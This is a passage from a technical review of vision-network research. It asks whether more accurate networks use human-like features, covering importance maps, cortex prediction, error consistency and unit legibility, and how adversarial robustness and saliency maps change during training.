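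The rise in alignment on ClickMe maps is expected, because the penalty trains the networks on maps of the same kind. If the gradients were taken from the logits, which can change while the predictions stay the same, a network could even have satisfied the penalty without changing what it relies on. The other experiment is therefore better evidence. People and networks had to find animals in partly hidden photographs, and the harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human way, especially the transformer's, although nobody had trained them for that.

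Networks can also be trained to match human gaze. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google, on maps of where people looked in photographs. The training changed only the self-attention weights, which control how much each patch of a picture draws on the other patches. Knights also trained a control network on the same maps, but shuffled them so that each was paired with the wrong photograph.

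The tuned network's attention matched human gaze better than the original network's or the control's on all five measures. Its attention also moved towards three known tendencies of human gaze, shown in the table below. The first two rows give the difference in attention between living and non-living things, and between small and large objects. The third gives the entropy of the attention map, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

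| Measure | People | Original network | Shuffled control | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

To test whether tuning changed accuracy, Knights compared the original and tuned networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted ones and on ObjectNet. The Bayes factors in favour of equal accuracy were 222, 243 and 89. A Bayes factor of 222 means that the results are 222 times as probable if the two networks are equally accurate as they are if their accuracy differs.

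The tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap in entropy, though, and about a seventh of the gap in the preference for living things, so a larger change might still hurt performance. Attention maps show where a transformer gathers information, which may differ from what its prediction depends on. People also look at many things they don't need to name an object.

When Knights applied a similar procedure to a ResNet-50, the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Its maps also became less like human gaze, with the correlation falling from 0.39 to 0.11. Because the training failed to align the network with people, the drop in accuracy does not show that alignment reduces accuracy. The procedure used Grad-CAM maps from one stage of the network instead of attention maps, so the two experiments are only roughly comparable.

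Training for both can therefore produce a network that is accurate and has human-like maps. But the features people use are probably not what makes networks accurate. If they were, ordinary training would already favour them, and moving a network's attention towards human gaze should have raised its accuracy, which instead stayed the same.

### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

Importance maps depend on what people choose to click. Brain recordings avoid this problem, and they once seemed to be strong evidence for premise 4. About a decade ago, Yamins and colleagues found that the units of networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in the *inferotemporal cortex*, a region of the primate brain that is important for recognising objects. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better.

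To measure this, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the units in one layer, then test the formula on new pictures. The network's score is the result for its best layer. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks this way.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that more accurate networks were no longer better at predicting how neurons respond. On three sets of recordings from Brain-Score, the more accurate of 104 networks had become worse at it. The researchers then tested 135 networks on more detailed recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey had looked at many different points in the same photographs, so the recordings showed which parts of a photograph made the neurons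 respond. A ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a ResNet with 84.9%. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings that suggest a face, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

These recordings came from 95 neurons and 14 photographs per monkey. The researchers recorded only in areas they had chosen because they respond to faces, so the results might be different elsewhere in the cortex. But the results agree with those from the three Brain-Score datasets, which used other pictures.

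In a 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues examined the relation over a wider range of accuracy. On Brain-Score, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' responses better, up to an accuracy of about 70%, where the best networks explained around half of the variation in the responses. Above that accuracy, the best scores declined. The researchers also found a similar turning point using the detailed recordings and several hundred networks from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, predicted the responses only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

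Among networks below the turning point in accuracy, prediction improved with ImageNet accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among those above it, neither size, architecture nor training data explained why some predicted better than others. The trend lines for the decline follow only the best-predicting networks at each accuracy, so they have the same weakness as the frontier in the study of importance maps. The evidence that the positive relation disappears is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

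Premise 4 may thus hold for weak networks. A network that labels 40% of photographs correctly can improve a great deal by learning what dogs and cars look like. A network that labels 80% correctly may already use most of the features people use, and further gains may come from other features.

In the 2023 study, harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the other networks. Their training used people's clicks but no recordings from monkeys. This is further evidence that the harmonizer changes what a network represents, because the test doesn't involve gradient maps. The result also suggests that training methods, more than network design, keep the most accurate networks from predicting responses in the cortex better.

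### Choosing the odd one out

People and networks also differ in which things they treat as similar. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million answers from people asked which of three pictures was the odd one out. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, no network could match more than about 67% of the answers, and guessing would match 33%.

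To get a network's answer, the researchers took the list of numbers that represents each picture in a late layer and computed the cosine of the angle between each pair of lists. They treated the pair with the highest cosine as the most similar and the remaining picture as the odd one out.

Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement. Accurate networks were capable of this kind of task. On a similar test that used the official groupings of CIFAR-100 classes instead of people's answers, agreement rose strongly with ImageNet accuracy. More accurate networks were better at matching these categories, but their similarity judgments were not much closer to people's.

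How a network was trained affected its agreement with people more than its architecture did. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally well, even though their accuracies varied widely. Changing the objective for one architecture, ResNet-50, changed its agreement substantially. Better data also seems to bring networks closer to people, since networks trained on captioned images, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed with people more. But among the networks trained on captioned images, the more accurate ones agreed with people less.

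The researchers then adjusted the representations without retraining the networks. They used people's answers about some of the objects to learn a linear transformation, which stretches and rotates the lists of numbers. This substantially improved agreement with people on other objects, and on two further datasets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity on a screen. The networks evidently already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently. Foods and animals were easy to recover, while royal and sports-related objects were not, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet.

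This result is compatible with a weak version of premise 4. Accurate networks may represent many of the features people use, along with others, but still compare pictures differently than people do.

### Making the same mistakes

If a network uses the same features as people, it should find the same pictures difficult. *Error consistency* measures how far two viewers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

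$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 80 pictures, $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38. Identical patterns of mistakes give 1.

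On this measure, the evidence favours the view that networks become more human-like as they become more accurate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, a benchmark in which people and networks classify altered pictures, such as noisy photographs, silhouettes and sketches. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the paper found that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 article that several studies found networks' decisions became more like people's as accuracy improved.

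A network's error consistency can change even when the network stays the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the benchmark's pictures before an open version of CLIP classified them, without retraining the network. The table also includes Imagen, a Google image generator that earlier researchers had used as a classifier. *Shape bias* is the tendency to follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin.

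| Viewer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Open CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Open CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Open CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between the network's error consistency and the average between people. Imagen, which held the previous record, shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The same step improved CLIP, so it may explain some of Imagen's result, which earlier researchers had suggested came from learning to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect of blurring to human eyesight. The people in the benchmark saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too short a time for the eye and the early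 visual system to pass on much fine detail. The best blur roughly matched what people's contrast sensitivity would let through.

So part of the apparent difference in strategy was a difference in what information reached the viewer. The experiment is still some evidence against premise 4. Using the fine detail raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points and made its mistakes less like people's. In this test, some of the network's accuracy therefore came from features that people were not using, though they might use more of them if they could look for longer.

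A difference in accuracy between a person and a network also limits their error consistency. Suppose the person is right on 72% of the pictures and the network on 95%. At best, the person also gets wrong every picture the network gets wrong, so they agree on 77% of the pictures. The agreement expected by chance is about 70%, so $\kappa$ can be no higher than about 0.24, however similar their methods are. If the network were also right on 72%, the limit would be 1. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on the whole benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, and that the limit drops towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

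They think the conflict is more than arithmetic, because a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people do not. That seems too strong, since a network could use the same features more reliably, without the lapses of attention that people have when pictures are shown briefly. A fall in error consistency among networks more accurate than people is therefore poor evidence that their features have become less human.

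The difficulty of the pictures also affects how closely a network's mistakes match people's. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the model-vs-human data after sorting the alterations by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They combined error consistency with a measure of how often a person and a network choose the same wrong label, then divided the result by the agreement between people. On mildly difficult pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers. On very difficult ones, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' mistakes had almost nothing in common with people's. Networks trained on both pictures and text matched people's mistakes well throughout.

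A study using only mild blur and noise could therefore conclude that the newer transformers' errors had become less human-like, while one using only severe alterations could conclude the opposite. The transformers were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear and barely altered pictures, so their mistakes on mildly difficult ones are another case where higher accuracy did not bring more human-like errors. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, though only four people saw each kind and strength of alteration.

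### Legible features inside the network

Researchers have also asked whether more capable networks have internal features that people can understand. In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the two-picture test of legibility to 80 units in each of nine networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and others that hardly activated it, then chose between the two new pictures. The researchers concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to understand.

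Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. Participants can answer correctly without knowing what a unit responds to, by using the pictures that hardly activate it. If those pictures show corn, and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, the other must be the answer. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, from which participants could learn almost nothing about the unit. If the weakly activating pictures didn't help, participants should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

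In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Against these new baselines, the ResNet-50 was 23 points above chance and the transformer 26 or 27, so the ranking reversed.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its baseline and gained 23, or about 57%. The transformer could gain about 46 and gained 26, which is also about 57%. Measured this way, the two networks are equally easy to understand. The control experiment shows that the ResNet-50's original 3-point lead means little, but it is only weak evidence that the transformer is easier to understand.

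Colin and colleagues designed two tests without a wrong answer to eliminate. They studied six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were *foundation models*, which learn from large collections without class labels and then serve many purposes. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. For each network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features and chose those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 photographs.

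Participants first studied a feature through nine photographs that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial picture made to activate it. In the *localizability* test, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scores 50 if the spot has average activity and 100 if it is the most active spot. Scores in between depend on the percentage of pixels that are less active than the spot. For example, if the average activity is higher than that of 70% of the pixels, a click on a spot more active than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

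In the *semanticity* test, participants described the feature in their own words. *Plausibility* is how similar a description is to the parts of the photographs that activated the feature, as measured by a CLIP model (chance level 0.19). *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks.

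| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet, but their features were harder to understand than those of ViT-B, a model of similar size. People's impressions of features can be misleading. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at predicting where those features would be active.

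None of the three interpretability scores correlated significantly with performance on ImageNet, on dividing a picture into objects and regions, or on telling which patches belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

Six networks are too few to show whether more accurate networks rely on the features people use. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability was −0.48, which is roughly compatible with any true value from −0.9, a strong trade-off, to +0.5, a moderate positive relation. The strongest correlation with performance was −0.77, between plausibility and performance at dividing up a picture, and it narrowly missed significance.

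The networks also differ in more than capability. Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ mainly in size, and the larger one scored higher on localizability and agreement, and about the same on plausibility. The test used ImageNet photographs and chose features by their importance for ImageNet classes. That may favour networks that learned from class labels, because their features have to separate classes that people have already named. Foundation models might have clear features that the test left out because they serve other purposes.

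Six networks are enough, however, to show that high accuracy does not guarantee legible features. DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but scored about 8 points lower on localizability, and each network's score is based on many features and participants.

Two other properties correlated with legibility. In networks with higher legibility scores, features were active in small regions of a picture instead of being spread across it; the correlation with this property, localizability, was 0.91. These networks also agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (0.84). Agreement on finer judgments, such as how alike two butterflies are, was not significantly related to legibility, and neither was overlap with human importance maps. The researchers tried many combinations of properties and scores, so the weaker of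 these correlations could be due to chance. The lack of a relation with importance maps is as uncertain as the lack of one with accuracy. One plausible explanation for it is that a network may rely on a dog's muzzle, as people do, but respond there to something nobody can name.

Training a network to develop features that respond to small regions may make it more legible. DINOv3's training encourages such features, and its localizability was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's, with no sign of a loss in capability. Other differences between the two networks could also have contributed.

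### The case for convergence

Despite such results, some researchers expect capable networks to end up with human-like features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because they all model the same world. People model that world too, so the networks' representations might also grow more like people's.

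Some evidence is consistent with the idea that more accurate networks rely on the features people use. Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets have similarity measures closer to people's judgments and make somewhat more human-like mistakes. Networks that learn from both pictures and text match people most closely across easy and difficult pictures. The linear transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues learned also shows that networks can contain much of what people use, even when a direct comparison makes them look quite different.

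In 2019, Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, who studies the internal features of neural networks. Olah conjectured that very simple networks are easy to understand, that somewhat more capable ones are harder because their concepts are muddled, and that networks become easier to understand again as their concepts get clearer, perhaps until those concepts go beyond the ones people have. If he is right, a negative trend among moderately capable networks is weak evidence about more capable ones. Tracing such a curve would take many similar networks at different levels of capability, and neither the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested nor the six in the later study come close to that. The rise and fall in cortex prediction resembles the last part of the curve, but a network that predicts a monkey's neurons well isn't necessarily one that a person can understand.

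Networks could also converge on features that people don't use. Fine texture and informative backgrounds help classify sharp, still photographs, so networks trained on similar photographs of this kind could come to rely on much the same features, including ones that a person glancing at the picture doesn't notice.

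## How accuracy, robustness and explanations change during training

Most of the comparisons so far are between fully trained networks. These networks usually differ in architecture, training data or both, and either difference could make one network both more accurate and less like people. Following a single network as it trains avoids this problem, because its architecture and data stay the same. Researchers save copies of the weights at chosen points in training, called *checkpoints*, and run the same tests on each copy. They measure training time in steps, which each update the weights using a small batch of examples, or in *epochs*, which are full passes through the training data.

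Comparing finished networks and tracking each network during training can give opposite answers. Suppose network A finishes with 70% accuracy and an overlap of 0.4 with human importance maps, and network B finishes with 85% and 0.3. Network B is more accurate but less like people, yet both networks may have started near zero on both measures and improved on both throughout training. Premise 4 concerns what happens as a network becomes more accurate, so tracking each network tests it more directly.

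Two properties can rise together during a single training run without either affecting the other. Many other things in a network also drift in one direction as it trains, including the size of its weights and its confidence.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, test accuracy rises quickly and then slowly, and researchers often train for as long as they can because extra epochs rarely do harm. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that extra epochs can do harm in adversarial training. After a certain point, the loss on perturbed training images kept falling while the loss on perturbed test images rose, which they call *robust overfitting*.

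Their main run repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. They reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. It also rose and then fell on other datasets and with both ways of limiting the attack.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
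|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score makes it look slightly too good. To see how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the same run, so the selection method does not explain the decline in robust accuracy.

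The researchers also tried to prevent robustness from declining late in training. Reducing the learning rate more gradually only made the decline smoother. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training pictures helped to varying degrees, but using any of them for the full training run did no better than stopping training early. Wider networks reached a higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoints, but they also lost robustness late in training.

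Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a clear advance. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. A comparison between robust networks can therefore depend as much on when training stopped as on the training method.

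The decline is not mathematically inevitable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that some large networks can fit their perturbed training examples almost perfectly and still do well on perturbed test examples, provided the data quality, class separation and attack size meet certain conditions. Even these networks perform worse on test examples than on training examples. The proof also constructs the networks directly, so it does not show that ordinary training would find them.

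### Robustness that appears late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, attacked networks throughout very long runs of standard training and found that robustness appeared well after test accuracy had levelled off. They call this *delayed robustness*. It resembles *grokking*, in which a network begins to label test examples correctly long after it has fitted the training examples. The usual finding, however, is that standard training produces no robustness at all.

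Their main example is a narrow ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched its clean accuracy after 200,000. With batches of 64 pictures, that would be about 13 and 256 epochs. A small network trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits also began to resist attack after about 10,000 steps (2,000 epochs in that case). They also saw the delay in other image networks and in a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. The attack on the language model changed the lists of numbers that represent the characters rather than the characters themselves.

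Their explanation is based on how a ReLU network divides up its inputs. Each unit switches on or off along a boundary, and between boundaries the whole network is linear. *Local complexity* counts how many of these boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of a picture. In most runs it fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again as the boundaries moved away from the pictures and gathered near the decision boundary. Robustness appeared during this last phase, which Humayun and colleagues call *region migration*. They say they have no theory of why this phase comes so late.

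Delayed robustness depends heavily on the network's design. *Batch normalization* rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a batch, and it tends to place the boundaries close to the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Most high-performing image networks use batch normalization, which may be one reason standard networks on RobustBench have robust accuracies of zero. Larger batches, larger networks and more training data made robustness appear sooner, while memorizing more random labels delayed region migration.

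The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack at the usual limit of 8/255, so almost equal accuracy with and without an attack would be remarkable there. Some of the effect may come from how the attack was set up. On CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of which changed a colour value by 0.0156. The steps add up to 0.156, so an attack that began at the original picture could not reach the two largest limits they tested, 0.16 and 0.20.

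Vanishing gradients are a more general worry. A network that labels every training picture correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. This is especially true without weight decay, which most of these runs didn't use. The gradient of the loss is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the true label. If the true label's score is 110 above every other label's, one minus that probability is about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, which is another case of obfuscated gradients.

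AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because it includes a gradient-free attack. Humayun and colleagues report that robustness to AutoAttack also rose late in a run in which accuracy itself was delayed. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that robustness to AutoAttack rose late in a network for handwritten digits, a character-level model of Shakespeare and Pythia 160M, a small language model.

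This makes it likely that some of the robustness is real, but the attacks were weak. The perturbation limit was 0.03 for handwritten digits, a tenth of the 0.3 that Boopathy and colleagues used on MNIST, and 0.001 for Pythia. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR images, the attack still changed about 60% of the predictions. The replication therefore supports the claim that standard networks gain some resistance to small perturbations late in training, but not that attacks stop mattering.

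### Large activations and distant boundaries

Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a cause of region migration. In many networks, a few internal values grow far larger than the rest, and these are known as *massive activations*. If a layer receives the values $x$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose a unit has weights (0.6, −0.8) and no bias. The values (0.5, 0.2) are 0.14 from its boundary. If the first value grows to 50, the distance becomes 29.84, and no small change to the input is likely to switch the unit off. One very large value can have this effect on every unit in the layer if each unit gives it enough weight. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the large value forward to later layers.

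To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained networks to zero. In the small vision transformer, zeroing four of them raised local complexity from 48 to 62 and reduced the share of predictions that survived the attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations hardly changed either figure. The rise in local complexity supports their account, but the robustness result is less clear because clean accuracy also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4% in the vision transformer and from 63.5% to 26.0% in the Shakespeare model. Damage that severe might make predictions easier to flip for other reasons.

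Low local complexity does not guarantee robustness. The three-pixel cat classifier is linear, so it has no boundaries between linear regions, yet a change of 0.1 per pixel flips its label. To be robust, a network also needs a gradient that is small relative to the gap between its class scores. Images of the trained networks in Humayun and colleagues suggest that training may also produce such gradients, since the steepest regions gathered near the decision boundary.

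If the boundaries move away from a picture, the gradient of each class score stays the same over a wider neighbourhood around that picture, so gradient maps should become more stable late in training. They might not become more recognisable, because a stable gradient can still look like noise.

### Agreement with human similarity judgments

Human alignment can follow a quite different course. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, measured it with pairs of distorted pictures. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions, for instance one blurred and one with noise, and chose the version closer to the original. A network chooses between them by comparing its internal features for the three patches.

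The network's score for each trio is the share of people who agree with its choice, and its *perceptual score* is the average times 100. If four people in five choose the blurred patch, a network scores 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other. Random guessing scores 50 on average. Because people disagree, even a perfect chooser would get only 73.9. An untrained network scores 64.3, slightly better than the best formula that compares low-level image features. A difference of one or two points is therefore a sizeable part of the 9.6 points available for improvement.

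Kumar and colleagues tracked five networks as they trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images. In all five, the perceptual score first rose with accuracy, then fell while accuracy kept rising. The table compares each network's score at its best checkpoint with its score after its usual training. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers, and the last two networks are vision transformers.

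| Network | Best score during training | Score after usual training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| ViT-B/8 | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| ViT-L/4 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

The ResNets' perceptual scores peaked when the networks labelled only 15% to 25% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The two deeper ResNets reached this peak within a few epochs. The transformers' scores peaked at around 60 epochs, when their accuracy was 40% to 50%. The ResNets' accuracy rose in jumps, and their perceptual scores fell in matching jumps. Validation accuracy never declined during these runs, so overfitting to the training pictures does not explain the fall.

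A comparison of trained networks with different depths gave a similar curve. Among ResNets of 2 to 200 layers, the one with six layers had the highest perceptual score. Past this peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. ResNet-200 and a three-layer ResNet had similar scores, although their accuracy differed by 45 points. The pattern during training here matches the pattern across trained networks, so the fall in the survey of 84 networks described earlier may not be due only to differences in architecture and data.

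Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall and could not confirm any. The fall remained when they compared whole-picture statistics instead of individual positions, and when they used only the best layer. Networks with low scores did not rely more on fine detail. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it. Fitting an extra linear layer to people's answers reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.8, which suggests that the deeper network still contains some of the missing information but weights it differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the odd-one-out task.

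The pictures limit what we can conclude about premise 4, because they are distorted only in low-level ways, such as noise, blur and altered colour. A good classifier should ignore most of these distortions, since a blurred dog is still a dog. The fall shows that this kind of perception starts to get worse early in training while accuracy keeps rising, but it does not show that the network stops using muzzles and ears.

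### Saliency maps at successive checkpoints

The clearest example of how explanations change during training comes from number theory. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026), a collection of tutorials, describes a small convolutional network that classifies elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations. The network has to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. Roughly speaking, a curve has rank 0 if its equation has finitely many solutions in fractions. The input is one number for each of the 1,229 primes below 10,000, describing how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime. On average, the two kinds of curve differ most at small primes, but this pattern can't be seen in any single curve.

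At several epochs, the tutorial averages the gradient of each class score over the test curves the network assigned to that class. After one epoch, the map was noise. By the fourth, it was smooth, with waves below about 4,000, and the maps for the two classes were nearly mirror images. By the seventh, nearly all the weight was on small primes, where the averages differ most. The network's final test accuracy was 99.88%.

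A function added to both class scores could have distorted these maps, but a large shared term would have shifted both maps in the same direction, so they would not have been mirror images. A more serious limit is that each map is an average over many curves. An averaged map can be smooth even when the map for each curve is noisy, and people usually look at maps one at a time. Howard and colleagues also caution that the network's use of the small primes does not mean it discovered the known pattern independently. They did not measure robustness.

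Daroya and colleagues used photographs and measured the structural similarity between each checkpoint's saliency map and the finished network's map. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the maps became more similar to the final one as accuracy rose. For Guided IG, a version of integrated gradients that takes a different path from the baseline to the picture, similarity and accuracy were not significantly correlated. This comparison is a useful test of the explanation methods, since a map ought to change while the network is learning. It is weak evidence about whether the maps improve, because the maps of a network that learned a shortcut would also approach their final form.

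In *Bridging Accuracy, Interpretability, and Robustness in Machine Learning Models*, a study in a high-school science journal, Arya (2024) saw Grad-CAM maps move from the background towards the object over 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. However, Arya judged only a handful of pictures by eye and tested robustness to random corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

There is less evidence on when a network's units become legible. Zimmermann and colleagues and Colin and colleagues tested finished networks, so their results don't show when the change happens. Humayun and colleagues offer an indirect argument based on *circuits*, the groups of connected units that carry out part of a calculation. Within one linear region, the same units are active for every input, so the network uses a single circuit. Crossing a boundary switches one unit on or off, which changes the circuit. As the boundaries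 move away from the data, fewer circuits operate near any one picture, particularly in the deeper layers.

They connect this with Nanda and colleagues' earlier account of grokking, in which a circuit forms and a late "cleanup" phase follows. Fewer circuits would give a researcher fewer things to explain, but each could still consist of units that nobody can name, and only a test with people would settle whether that is so.

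### Possible joint courses

These studies each follow one or two of the three properties, and their results fit several overall patterns.

| Possible course | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations take shape as accuracy rises | Howard and colleagues; Daroya and colleagues | No attacks |
| Robustness appears after accuracy levels off | Humayun and colleagues; Fahradyan and colleagues | Strong attacks; legibility tests with people |
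| Robustness peaks and then falls | Rice and colleagues, adversarial training only | No explanations |
| Human alignment peaks early and then falls | Kumar and colleagues, for low-level similarity | No attacks |
| All three rise together | None under attack | All three at the same checkpoints |

In a single training run, a network might agree best with people's similarity judgments in the first few epochs, develop structured saliency maps soon afterwards, and gain some robustness only after hundreds of epochs. At most points in the run, one property would be rising while another stayed flat or fell. The evidence for these changes comes from different networks and datasets, so nobody knows whether any network follows this sequence. The study that found three regimes of robustness doesn't settle the question either, because it varied the strength of training rather than its length.

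The missing experiment would measure accuracy, robustness and interpretability at the same checkpoints. ImageNet photographs would suit it, because the ClickMe game has already supplied human importance maps for many of them. The experiment would use standard and adversarial training, each with and without batch normalization, and repeat each of the four combinations with five random seeds, for a total of 20 runs. Several seeds are necessary because Margeloiu and colleagues found that the seed alone could noticeably change a saliency map. The checkpoints should be close together at first and further apart later, since Kumar's peak comes within a few epochs and delayed robustness may take hundreds.

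At each checkpoint, researchers would need to measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes, and compute gradient maps from log-probabilities. They could then score the maps for overlap with human maps, stability under slight noise, and faithfulness, which they would test by covering the marked regions with natural-looking content. Testing whether people can interpret individual units requires many participants, so researchers might be able to afford it at only four or five checkpoints.

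The main thing to control would be confidence, which usually grows during standard training. Nourelahi and colleagues found that deletion and insertion scores follow it closely. Dividing each checkpoint's class scores by a constant, chosen so that all checkpoints have the same average confidence, would remove much of that effect without changing any predicted label. A few runs with a constant learning rate would also help, because reducing the rate can change accuracy, robustness and human alignment at once.

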